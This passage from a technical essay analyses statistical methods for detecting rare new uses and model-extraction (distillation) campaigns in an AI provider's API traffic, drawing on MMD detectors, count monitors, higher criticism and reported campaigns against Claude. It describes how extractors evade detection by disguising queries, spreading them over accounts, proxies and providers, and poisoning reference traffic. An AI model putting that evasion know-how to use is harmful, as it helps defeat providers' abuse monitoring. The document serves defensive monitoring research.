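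Like DriftInspector, these methods get almost no signal from a new use that the model handles correctly. Domino discards clusters where the predictions match the labels. In InfEmbed's formula, y − p is close to zero for any confident, correct answer, so all such answers look nearly alike, whatever their subject.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well clustering finds slices when it doesn't use the model's errors. On four image datasets, k-means applied to embeddings alone had a precision-at-10 of only 0.05 to 0.21, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino. But Spotlight, which also uses errors, scored about as badly as k-means, so an error signal is not enough by itself. The comparison doesn't show that k-means misses new topics, because the slices in these datasets often depended on a detail such as the background of a photograph.

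### How large clusters absorb small ones

Suppose 28 of the 40 requests in the cluster belong to the new use and the other 12 are ordinary, six from each week. If the algorithm had put the same 28 into a typical cluster of 800, 414 of that cluster's requests would have come from this week, compared with the 400 expected by chance. That excess is one standard deviation, and about four of the 25 clusters would have an excess at least that large by chance.

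Clustering algorithms tend to favor large clusters. Domino's mixture model and k-means both fit a limited number of clusters to the data as a whole. Using one of these clusters for a group of 28 requests improves the fit for only those requests, while using it to split a broad topic improves the fit for hundreds. Many methods also deliberately exclude small groups or rank them lower, because they are often noise. In the Domino experiments, Spotlight could not return a slice with less than 2% of the data. Konforti and colleagues' ranking gives very small slices a lower score.

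A tree like Zeng and colleagues' could help, because their search continues below a node that shows nothing unusual. The search could find the 40 requests inside the cluster of 800 if k-means had separated them from the rest and the minimum size allowed a group that small.

The running example needs far more data than these samples of 10,000. With the full billion requests a day, 25 clusters would hold 40 million each. If the provider compared one day with the day before, the 1,000 new requests would shift their cluster's balance between the two days by about a tenth of a standard deviation. To get a shift of five standard deviations, the provider would need about 50,000 clusters of 20,000 requests a day, with all of the new use in one of them. Sampling error would then cause a false alarm only about once in 70 days. But any ordinary topic of that size would produce the same signal by growing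 5% overnight, and many of the 50,000 topics would do so every day.

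## Model extraction hidden in ordinary API traffic

Some misuse involves no errors or unusual topics, so a search for clusters of mistakes would miss it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning. Any office worker might send this prompt, but variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, because the senders wanted to train a rival model on the answers.

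Model extraction means copying a model without its owner's permission. The copier sends the model a large number of queries, records the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. Engineers call training on another model's answers distillation, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Extraction queries mostly arrive through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests automatically.

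Someone copying a model needs many answers, so queries that look harmless individually may still reveal the campaign when examined together. Liu and colleagues, whose mixture formula describes the running example, used this idea to build a detector that compares whole windows of traffic with past traffic instead of evaluating each query by itself.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The detector uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between two batches of embeddings mentioned earlier. The calculation starts with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two embeddings are. Liu and colleagues use the common kernel

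k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly the similarity fades. They base it on the median distance between ordinary queries and average the results over four widths, so that the outcome depends less on any one choice.

For a batch X of m texts and a batch Y of n texts, the squared MMD is

MMD²(X, Y) = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

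where the first two sums leave out the comparison of a text with itself. In words, it is the average similarity within the first batch, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both batches come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the batches differ, texts resemble their own batch more than the other one, and the result is positive.

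Suppose the average similarity is 0.50 between two ordinary queries, 0.60 between two of the copier's queries, and 0.45 between an ordinary query and one of the copier's. The squared MMD between ordinary and copying traffic is then 0.50 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.20. If the copier's queries make up only a share ρ of a window, the MMD between that window and ordinary traffic is multiplied by ρ, and the squared MMD by ρ². A window with 5% copying traffic therefore has an expected squared MMD of 0.05² × 0.20 = 0.0005.

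### Setting the threshold without examples of attacks

Deciding whether a value like 0.0005 is unusual requires knowing how much two batches of ordinary traffic differ by chance. Liu and colleagues estimate this from ordinary queries alone, without examples or descriptions of attacks. They put 80% of the queries into a reference pool and keep the other 20% for testing. They then draw 1,000 pairs of batches from the pool, calculate the squared MMD for each pair, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those values.

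When a new window of 1,500 queries arrives, the detector compares it with 20 batches from the pool and averages the results. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold. The alarm applies to the whole window, so staff still have to find the queries responsible.

A threshold at the 95th percentile should give false alarms on about 5% of ordinary windows, but the measured rate was only 0.3%. This is probably because a window's score is averaged over 20 reference batches, which removes some of the chance variation, while the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more. When Liu and colleagues used one reference batch, the false alarm rate was 5.3%, and with five it was 0.3%. The detector is therefore stricter than its nominal setting and loses some statistical power.

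### Results on fourteen pairs of datasets

The main experiment is an injection test, in which researchers add known cases to ordinary traffic and count how often the detector raises an alarm. Liu and colleagues paired attack queries from four published extraction methods with ordinary queries from public datasets, making fourteen pairs, and ran each pair three times with different random draws. The table compares MMD with Mahalanobis distance, an older measure of how far a text lies from the centre of the ordinary traffic.

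| Attack queries in a window of 1,500 | Share of the window | Alarms with MMD | Alarms with Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 0% | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 75 | 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 150 | 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 375 | 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 750 | 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 1,500 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 0.3% false-alarm rate is based on six alarms in 2,100 ordinary windows, and some of the fourteen pairs share the same ordinary queries, so the true rate could easily be two or three times higher or lower. The rate is also per window, and the service in the running example receives enough traffic each day to fill about 667,000 windows of 1,500 queries, so it would get about 2,000 false alarms a day.

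At a share of 5%, power averaged 59.0% but ranged from 4% to 100%. The detector always noticed extraction prompts that wrapped questions in a fixed template. The BERT-API attacks, which target an older kind of language model, give a cleaner comparison because Liu and colleagues tried two versions of the attack queries against the same four sets of ordinary queries. Power at 5% ranged from 65% to 91% when the copier sent strings of random words, and from 4% to 53% when the copier sent text from Wikipedia. At a share of 10%, the detector caught all or nearly all of the windows for twelve of the fourteen pairs, but only 51% and 61% for the other two, both of which used Wikipedia text.

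The ordinary traffic in these tests is much less varied than a real provider's. Most of it comes from research datasets with one kind of text each, such as film reviews or news articles. Only one pair uses real chatbot conversations, a collection of questions related to medicine. For that pair, power at a 5% share averaged 47% and differed widely between the three runs, though it reached 100% at a 10% share. The choice of embedding model has a smaller effect. Across five models, average power at a 5% share ranged from 52% to 72%, with false alarm rates of at most 1.7%.

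Liu and colleagues also found that copiers who choose queries resembling ordinary traffic are somewhat harder to detect when their queries are a small share of the traffic, but they end up with worse copies.

### Distance from the centre and single queries

The Mahalanobis distance of an embedding z is

√[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where μ is the mean of the ordinary embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. A given deviation counts for more in a direction where ordinary queries vary little. The adapted detector averages this distance over the window and raises an alarm if the average is unusually high or low.

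It catches more of the 5% windows than MMD does, but with nearly fifty times as many false alarms. Some of the extra catches come from flagging windows regardless of their content. On the medical questions, the mean and spread of its false alarm rate imply that it flagged every ordinary window in one of the three runs and none in the other two. Its detection rate on the 5% windows has exactly the same mean and spread, so in one run it probably flagged every window of either kind.

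Mahalanobis distance can still outperform MMD. For one attack against a hate speech dataset, it detected 99% of the 5% windows without any false alarms, while MMD detected 54%. Measuring distance from the centre works well if the attack queries are unusually far from it. MMD can also detect queries that lie at a normal distance but cluster in unusual places. In one test with Wikipedia text, where attack queries made up a quarter of the window, MMD detected every window and Mahalanobis distance detected 57%.

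A fairer comparison would set both detectors to the same false alarm rate. On five of the pairs, lowering MMD's threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised its power at 5% from 74.4% to 83.6%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 0.0% to 1.6%.

Scoring queries one at a time works much less well, because most extraction queries are not strange enough for such methods to pick out. Liu and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a random attack query gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. DATE, a method for finding unusual text, scored 49.5%. Mahalanobis distance scored a weak 70.1%, though it had scored at least 97.6% in its original use, spotting requests outside a system's intended scope.

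Larger windows make up for this by combining weak evidence from many queries. On the same five pairs, when attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, power rose from 1.2% for windows of 100 queries to 74.4% for windows of 1,500. When they made up 10%, it rose from 4.8% to 93.6%. At the lower share, a window of 100 contains only five attack queries, too few to stand out from chance differences between small batches.

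### When the reference already contains the attack

All this assumes that the past traffic contains no attack queries. If a provider has not yet noticed a campaign, some of the campaign's queries may well be in the reference pool. Liu and colleagues tested this case by adding attack queries to the pool and recalculating the threshold.

The mixture formula predicts that if attack queries make up a share ε of the reference and ρ of the window, the underlying MMD between the two is |ρ − ε| times the MMD between purely ordinary and purely attack traffic. The detector therefore responds to the size of the difference between the shares, regardless of which is larger. The table arranges the results by that difference. They come from a single run, so some differ slightly from the earlier averages.

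| Attack share in the reference | Attack share in the window | Difference (percentage points) | Windows with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.0% |
| 1% | 0% | 1 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 4 | 31.0% |
| 0% | 5% | 5 | 59.7% |
| 5% | 0% | 5 | 62.7% |
| 5% | 10% | 5 | 57.4% |
| 10% | 5% | 5 | 62.6% |
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 88.6% |
| 0% | 10% | 10 | 90.0% |
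| 10% | 0% | 10 | 93.9% |

The prediction fits very well. In each of the four combinations where the share of attack traffic in the reference and the window differed by five percentage points, the detector flagged about 60% of windows. In one of these combinations, the alarms were false. With 5% contamination in the reference, the detector flagged 62.7% of clean windows and almost none of the windows that were 5% attack traffic, because it had learned the attack as part of normal traffic.

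Even 1% contamination cut detection power by almost half at a share of 5%. The false alarm rate didn't change, so a provider watching only for excessive false alarms wouldn't notice the problem.

Liu and colleagues recommend building the reference from trusted traffic and controlling how it is updated. A provider could, for instance, use only traffic from long-standing customers whose identity it has verified. But these customers may not represent everyone else, and a fixed reference goes out of date as ordinary use changes. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of an outdated reference, because the ordinary test windows come from the same datasets as the reference. In real traffic, changes in ordinary use would add to the 0.3%.

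### An extrapolation to one in a million

The smallest share in these tests, 5%, is 50,000 times the prevalence in the running example. Nobody has run the detector at a prevalence that low, but the formula can be used to extrapolate.

The signal, the expected squared MMD, is proportional to ρ². The noise is the scatter of the squared MMD between two batches of ordinary traffic, and it shrinks in proportion to the number of requests in the window. (The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but here the error is squared.) To keep the same power, the window therefore has to grow by the square of the factor by which the prevalence falls:

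1,500 × (0.05 / 0.000001)² = 1,500 × 2.5 billion = 3.75 trillion requests.

At one billion requests a day, collecting 3.75 trillion requests takes a little over ten years. The detector would then find the new use with the same 59% power, provided that ordinary traffic stayed exactly the same throughout. It would also need reference batches of the same size from before the new use began. Starting from the 10% row, where power was 93.7%, the same calculation gives 15 trillion requests, or about 41 years.

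In a one-day window of one billion requests, the smallest use the detector could find with 59% power has a prevalence of about 61 in a million, or 61,000 requests a day. The new use would have to grow to 61 times its original size to reach that level.

The exact numbers assume that the new use is as distinct from ordinary traffic as the attack queries were in the tests. The traffic needed falls with the square of the underlying MMD between the new use and everything else, so a quarter of the traffic would be enough if the MMD were twice as large, and four times as much would be needed if it were half as large. The earlier test of a single mean follows the same square law, but needed only about 86 days for 90% power because it assumed a measure on which the new use stood out sharply. MMD can be used without choosing such a measure, but it tests the whole distribution at once, so it includes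 chance variation that a count within one narrow cluster would mostly ignore.

Ordinary changes in traffic are a bigger obstacle than the waiting time. The small shift in one familiar topic described earlier was 100 times the size of the new use, so it contributes 10,000 times as much to the squared MMD if the topic is as distinct as the new use. A bigger window makes this worse, because the detector becomes sensitive enough to raise an alarm at every harmless change of this kind.

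### Distillation campaigns against Claude

Real extraction campaigns can be much larger than one request in a million. In February 2026, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes further activity by seven companies. The largest campaign, which the report attributes to Alibaba, produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, it produced nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

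Anthropic doesn't publish how many requests Claude receives, so outsiders can't calculate the campaign's share of traffic. In the running example, 3 million requests a day would be 0.3% of traffic. By the same extrapolation, MMD would reach 59% power with a window of about 417,000 requests, which the service receives in 36 seconds. But a daily change of 0.3% could have many innocent explanations, such as a large new customer.

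Other operations were smaller. The September report attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, over 12 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, and over 3.4 million to Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, in 17 days. It attributes over 400,000 exchanges in 20 days to a campaign by Xiaomi, which is about 20,000 a day, or 20 in a million on the service in the running example. One company began with a trial of just over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning (the working it writes before it answers). Most failed, but the company used the successful methods in a larger campaign. The trial was not much bigger than the new use in the running example, and detecting it would have given early warning of the campaign.

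Anthropic linked the accounts mainly through evidence other than the text of the requests. In February, it listed matching internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, apparently to spread the work between them. Details in the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at the company. The timing of the MiniMax campaign matched the company's published product plans, and nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

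By September, Anthropic was using metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts belonging to proxy services, which resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. Staff then try to attribute the activity to an organisation, so they can act against all its accounts together. Anthropic also has classifiers trained to recognise extraction attempts. Every request in Alibaba's campaign, for example, contained the same instruction, meant to make Claude write out its reasoning. Once somebody finds such an instruction, a simple text search can find many of the other accounts using it.

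The September report gives no measure of how well detection works. It doesn't estimate how many campaigns escaped notice, give a false alarm rate for linking accounts, or state how large each campaign was when staff first noticed it. That last figure is the most relevant to finding small new uses. The February report says only that Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still active.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that a two-stage classifier has a false positive rate below 0.1 percent, and that Anthropic often closed accounts less than two hours after a campaign began.

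These numbers concern a type of attack that Anthropic had already studied, so they provide little evidence about a use nobody has described. An estimate of harvested data also can't include campaigns nobody has found. And if the 0.1% is a rate per request, a classifier with a rate just below that, run on every request in the running example, could wrongly flag almost a million a day.

Other providers have the same problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation to extract its models' protected reasoning. The earliest observed activity was in the first week of July.

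### Grouping by account and shared infrastructure

Anthropic's investigators avoid much of the dilution by looking at individual accounts instead of all traffic together. A use can be one in a million requests overall and still make up most of what a few accounts send.

Suppose the 1,000 requests in the running example come from 20 accounts that each send 100 requests a day, half of them for the new use. Grouping these accounts yields 2,000 requests a day and raises the prevalence of the new use 500,000-fold, to 50%, without anyone reading a request. The group fills a window of 1,500 requests within a day, and in the experiment MMD detected every window with 50% attack queries. Testing each account separately would take longer, because one account needs 15 days to fill the window.

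The campaigns Anthropic describes differ greatly in how much each account sent. The last column of this table shows the average number of exchanges per account per day.

| Operation, as attributed by Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million in a day | more than 3,500 | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 in 20 days | more than 1,500 | about 13 |
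| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | about 6 |

An average account in the Alibaba campaign, at 860 requests a day, would fill a window of 1,500 requests in less than two days. One of the Moonshot accounts, at six a day, would need about nine months. (In that operation, according to Anthropic, Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers for training.) A provider can catch a campaign spread this thinly only if it first links the accounts, for example through a shared payment card, a shared internet address or identical timing.

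Proxy services weaken such links by mixing customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and combined distillation with unrelated requests. Grouping the accounts in a network still helps. If a network carries 100,000 requests a day and 1,000 of them belong to the new use, that use makes up 1% of the network's traffic. By the same extrapolation, MMD would need a window of 37,500 requests to reach 59% power, which the network would supply in nine hours. But a proxy service's other customers may come from a few countries and share a few interests, so their traffic could differ from the general reference even without any extraction. The provider would therefore have to compare the network's traffic with the same network's past traffic or with traffic from similar networks.

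The same difficulty affects single accounts. Liu and colleagues treat their ordinary windows as the traffic of normal users, but they draw each window at random from a dataset, not from one user's history. A real customer's requests cover a much narrower range. A law firm's latest 1,500 requests would probably differ from average traffic at least as clearly as a copier's do, and the detector would flag both. We therefore can't apply the 0.3% false alarm rate to individual accounts. A provider could compare an established customer's requests with that customer's past traffic, but a new account has no past traffic.

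Signals that don't depend on what the requests are about avoid this problem. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends monitoring new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and accounts whose use is out of proportion to their subscription. These signals suit extraction because it requires many requests, but they would be less useful against a dangerous new use that each person needs only a few times.

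Links between accounts also stop being useful once the operators switch accounts. When Anthropic banned the first of Alibaba's two main pools, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some accounts in the campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so shared infrastructure doesn't always mean a single operator.

Grouping accounts within one provider may not be enough either. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies extracting models deliberately spread their campaigns over several providers and platforms, and some intermediaries automatically obscure details that identify users. If a campaign divides its requests equally among ten providers of the same size, its prevalence at each is a tenth of what it would be at one, and a whole-traffic MMD test at any of them needs a window 100 times as large. The agencies therefore advise model providers,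 cloud platforms and intermediaries to compare what they see.

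## Counting categories and the theory of rare signals

When many unconnected people take up the same use, their requests may share a subject even if the people share no payment card or internet address that a provider could trace. A provider can sort all its traffic into categories, count the requests in each and compare the counts with past traffic. Counting takes little computing power and can detect a use as small as the one in the running example, but only if the use falls into one small category whose ordinary traffic is steady.

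### RankShift

Ahmed (2026), in *RankShift*, describes a monitor developed at Microsoft for events that fall into named categories, such as failed sign-ins sorted by source address. RankShift turns the counts in a window into shares, so growth in total traffic alone has no effect. If a category had the share q in past traffic known to be harmless and has the share p now, its contribution is

c = (p − q)² / q.

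The window's score, X, is the sum of all the categories' contributions. In Ahmed's example, one address grows from 2% to 30% of failed sign-ins while the total stays at 100 a minute. That address contributes 0.28² / 0.02 = 3.92 of the total score of 4.00. An engineer can therefore see which address caused the alarm, whereas a graph of total failed sign-ins would stay flat.

Dividing by q gives more weight to rare categories. A rise of one percentage point counts a hundred times as much in a category with 0.1% of past traffic as in one with 10%. To avoid dividing by zero when a category is new, RankShift adds one imaginary event to the past traffic and splits it equally among all categories.

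RankShift sets its alarm threshold by scoring a separate calibration set of n harmless windows. If k of these score at least as high as the new window, the new window's p-value is (k + 1) / (n + 1). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme when nothing has changed. If RankShift raises an alarm only when the p-value is 5% or less, its false alarm rate is at most 5% per window, provided that future harmless windows resemble those in the calibration set.

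### Tests on system logs

Ahmed tested RankShift on logs from a distributed file system (HDFS) and two supercomputers (BGL and Thunderbird), in which people had labelled the abnormal events. Ahmed compared RankShift with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal windows and flags any window it reconstructs badly as suspicious.

AUROC is the chance that an abnormal window scores higher than a normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns show results with the alarm set to a false alarm rate of 5% per window.

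| Logs | Samples | Categories | AUROC, RankShift | AUROC, autoencoder | RankShift's false alarms | Abnormal windows RankShift caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 575,061 file blocks | 29 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 4.1% | 100% |
| BGL | 3,619 hours | 644 | 0.699 | 0.864 | 3.8% | 76% |
| Thunderbird | 30,120 minutes | 1,025 | 0.983 | 0.949 | 4.6% | 21% |

On Thunderbird, RankShift ranks windows almost perfectly but catches only a fifth of the abnormal ones. Ahmed attributes this to AUROC covering all possible thresholds, while the last column covers one strict threshold. That can't be the whole explanation, because a detector with Thunderbird's alarm rates has an AUROC of at most about 0.94. The age of the reference must also play a part. On the two supercomputers, Ahmed measured AUROC with a reference from the first half of the log and test windows from the second half, but took both from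 the second half to measure alarm rates. An old reference clearly hurt RankShift's performance on BGL, since its AUROC there was 0.923 when Ahmed split the log at random.

Another experiment kept the number of events constant. Ahmed copied 400 normal BGL windows and moved some of each copy's events from its largest categories into five rare ones. The target was to move 30% of the events, but many windows had too few to move, so the average was 18.5%. RankShift's AUROC was 0.787 and the autoencoder's was 0.771, while a monitor of total volume would have scored 0.5. When the events went into five common categories instead, the autoencoder's AUROC fell to 0.594 and RankShift's fell to 0.398, which means RankShift usually rated the altered windows as more normal than the originals.

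Even in the successful result, the change was 185,000 times as large as one in a million, and the windows could be as small as 20 events. The experiments show that the method is fast, since it scored 64 million events in about 12 seconds and a billion might take three minutes. They don't show how sensitive it is in heavy traffic, so that has to be calculated.

### One cluster among 100,000

Suppose a provider divides its billion daily requests by subject into 100,000 clusters that each normally get 10,000 requests a day, and all 1,000 requests from the new use fall into one cluster. If requests arrive independently of one another, a cluster's daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The standard deviation here is 100 requests, so the new use raises the cluster's count by 10 standard deviations.

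This would barely change RankShift's total score. Multiplying a category's contribution by the number of requests in the window gives the square of its deviation in these units, so the cluster adds about 100 to the scaled total. The other clusters add about 1 each by chance, and the sum of 100,000 such terms has a standard deviation of about 450, so the total moves by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. In *The Sparse Poisson Means Model*, Arias-Castro and Wang (2015) prove more generally that when the number of changed categories is far below the square root of the total number, a Pearson sum can be powerless against changes that other tests detect easily.

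The provider should therefore test each cluster separately. But at a false alarm rate of 5% per cluster, 100,000 clusters would produce 5,000 false alarms a day. The Bonferroni correction reduces these by dividing the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1% per day, each cluster's false alarm rate must be one in ten million, which corresponds to about 5.2 standard deviations on a bell curve. The new use is well past that. With this threshold, the provider would have a 90% chance of detecting a use of about 650 requests within a day, whereas the extrapolation for MMD gave a 59% chance at 61,000.

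The new requests are much easier to detect if they all land in the same cluster. If they are spread evenly over 20 clusters, each cluster gains 50 requests, or half a standard deviation. On any day, about 31% of the unaffected clusters would be at least that far above their average by chance.

### Natural variation

Traffic on real topics varies much more than it would if requests arrived independently. Microsoft AI's *It's About Time* (2025), an analysis of 37.5 million Copilot conversations, found differences between weekdays and weekends and a surge of questions about Valentine's Day in February. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found daily and weekly cycles on top of slower changes in the volume and kinds of requests. A provider can allow for the regular cycles by comparing a Tuesday with earlier Tuesdays, but that doesn't help with news events, deadlines or large customers.

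Customers who send many requests at once are an important source of variation. *ServeGen* (2025) found that requests to production models often arrive in bursts, and that the behaviour of individual clients explains much of the pattern. Suppose the 10,000 requests in a cluster come from about 100 customers who send 100 each. If customers decide independently whether to use the service that day, the number of customers has a standard deviation of 10, so the number of requests has a standard deviation of 1,000, or 10% of the cluster.

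If a cluster with an average of λ requests also varies naturally by a fraction v, its standard deviation is

√(λ + v²λ²).

The first term is counting noise, which becomes relatively smaller as traffic grows. The second term grows in proportion to the traffic, so collecting more requests doesn't reduce it. With λ = 10,000 and v = 10%, the standard deviation is about 1,005 requests, and the new use raises the count by one standard deviation. About 16,000 clusters would rise by at least that much on an ordinary day. To be detected with 90% power, the use would need about 6,500 requests a day in that cluster, ten times as many as with counting noise alone.

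Smaller clusters lower this floor. In the table, the 1,000 requests all fall in one cluster, and the size of that cluster varies. The threshold rises slightly from row to row because there are more clusters to test.

| Normal requests per cluster per day | Number of clusters | Rise with counting noise only (standard deviations) | Rise with 10% natural variation (standard deviations) | Bonferroni threshold at 1% per day (standard deviations) |
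|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 32 | 9.5 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 10,000,000 | 100 | 71 | 6.0 |

The lower rows are optimistic, because small topics probably vary by more than 10%. A cluster with 1,000 requests from ten customers who send 100 each would vary by about 32%. The new use would then add only 3.2 standard deviations, which is below the threshold. Finer clustering is also more likely to split the new use across several clusters.

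Counting accounts instead of requests removes the variation due to heavy users. If the cluster of 10,000 requests normally came from 100 accounts and the new use added 200 more, the number of accounts would triple, a rise of 20 standard deviations. But an operator who sent all 1,000 requests from one account would add only one to the count, too small a change to detect.

### False discovery rate control

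The Bonferroni correction is strict because it guards against even one false alarm. If staff can look at a list of suspicious clusters each day, a few mistakes on the list may be acceptable. The usual method for producing such a list, from Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of clusters on the list that have not really changed. Donoho and Jin (2015) compare this method with their own approach in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*.

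The procedure sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at or below q × k / N, where q is the acceptable share of mistakes. It then lists the k clusters with the smallest p-values. The threshold is less strict when more clusters show strong evidence of change. With 100,000 clusters and q = 10%, a list of one cluster requires a p-value of at most one in a million, or about 4.8 standard deviations, while a list of 50 requires p-values of at most one in 20,000, or 3.9 standard deviations.

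That is of limited help with AI traffic, since most real changes are harmless. Suppose ordinary events have really changed 900 clusters, and the procedure lists 1,000. The threshold has then fallen to about 3.1 standard deviations, so the new use gets onto the list more easily, but it is one entry among 1,000. The procedure has worked as intended, because 90% of the entries are real changes. But if only one entry is dangerous, precision for dangerous uses is 0.1%, and staff would still need a way to rank the list by risk.

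### Higher criticism

Neither method helps much when a use is spread so thinly that no single cluster stands out, but there might still be slightly more clusters with moderately high counts than expected. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) turns this idea into a test, starting from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. In the story, a young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, and a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

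Tukey proposed measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance, in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin calculate this excess at every significance level up to some maximum, and take the largest value. If π₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of N p-values, the higher criticism statistic is

HC = max over i of √N × (i/N − π₍ᵢ₎) / √(π₍ᵢ₎(1 − π₍ᵢ₎)).

If 100,000 clusters are unchanged and their counts follow a bell curve, about 135 should be more than three standard deviations above their averages. This number has a standard deviation of about 11.6, so if the provider finds 200, the excess at that level is 65 / 11.6 = 5.6 standard deviations. In Donoho and Jin's simulations with 125,000 tests, a version of the statistic that leaves out p-values below 1/N exceeded 3.99 only 1% of the time by chance. The provider would therefore have good evidence that something had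 changed, even if no cluster had reached the Bonferroni threshold, but it would not know which of the 200 clusters were responsible.

Leaving out the smallest p-values makes the statistic more stable, since a single chance result can otherwise dominate it. But it also discards most of the evidence when a new use falls entirely in one cluster, so a provider would also want to run a Bonferroni test.

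Donoho and Jin tried the higher criticism statistic on a million simulated measurements, after raising the average of 1,000 of them by about two standard deviations. The largest of a million unaffected measurements is about five standard deviations above average by chance, so the 1,000 are hard to pick out individually. Over 100 repetitions, the statistic's values with and without the 1,000 raised measurements were still well separated.

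### The detection boundary

There is a limit to how thinly a signal can be spread before no test can find it. To state the limit, Donoho and Jin describe N independent measurements, of which a share N^(−β) have their averages raised by √(2r ln N) standard deviations. A larger β means that the signal is rarer, and a larger r means that it is stronger. The boundary, which builds on earlier work by Ingster, is

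ρ(β) = β − 1/2, if 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², if 3/4 < β < 1.

If r is above ρ(β), the probabilities of a missed signal and a false alarm both go to zero as N grows. Higher criticism achieves this without requiring r or β as inputs. If r is below ρ(β), even the best test for that exact r and β becomes no better than guessing as N grows. The Bonferroni test and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure require r to exceed the second branch's formula over the whole range of β, so higher criticism has an advantage only on the first branch.

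With 100,000 clusters, √(2 ln N) is about 4.8. The table converts the boundary into numbers of requests for clusters that normally get 10,000 requests a day and have only counting noise.

| Affected clusters | β | ρ(β) | Extra requests per cluster, higher criticism | Extra requests per cluster, Bonferroni | Smallest total, higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 265 | 265 | 2,700 |
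| 20 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 235 | 235 | 4,700 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 152 | 176 | 15,000 |

The new use, with 50 requests in each of 20 clusters, is far below the boundary. A direct calculation shows that no test on a single day's counts can detect it with a probability more than two percentage points above the test's false alarm rate. This holds even if the test's designer knows how many clusters the new use affects and by how much, but not which ones.

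The boundary applies as N goes to infinity, and 100,000 clusters are too few for the figures in the table to guarantee detection. To detect a use spread over 20 clusters with 90% power, the Bonferroni test at 1% per day needs about 400 extra requests in each, or 8,000 in total. It needs only 650 when the use is all in one cluster, so spreading it out raises the minimum detectable prevalence about twelvefold.

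I find the theory more useful as a warning about clustering than as an argument for higher criticism. With 100,000 clusters, higher criticism has a theoretical advantage only when the new use affects between about 18 and 316 of them, and when it affects 100, the boundary is only 14% lower. Putting all the requests from the new use into one cluster would help far more. Since nobody knows in advance how broad the use will be, a provider could count requests at several levels, from broad topics to narrow ones.

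### More general versions

The basic theory assumes bell-curve noise and an equal rise in every affected category. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, replaced both assumptions with general distributions. They derived the detection boundary from the likelihood ratio (how much more probable a measurement is if it comes from the signal than from noise), and showed that higher criticism still detects signals down to that boundary under mild conditions. When signal strength varies between categories, the categories with the strongest signal can determine the boundary. A use whose requests fall mostly in a few categories may therefore be detectable even if the average rise is small.

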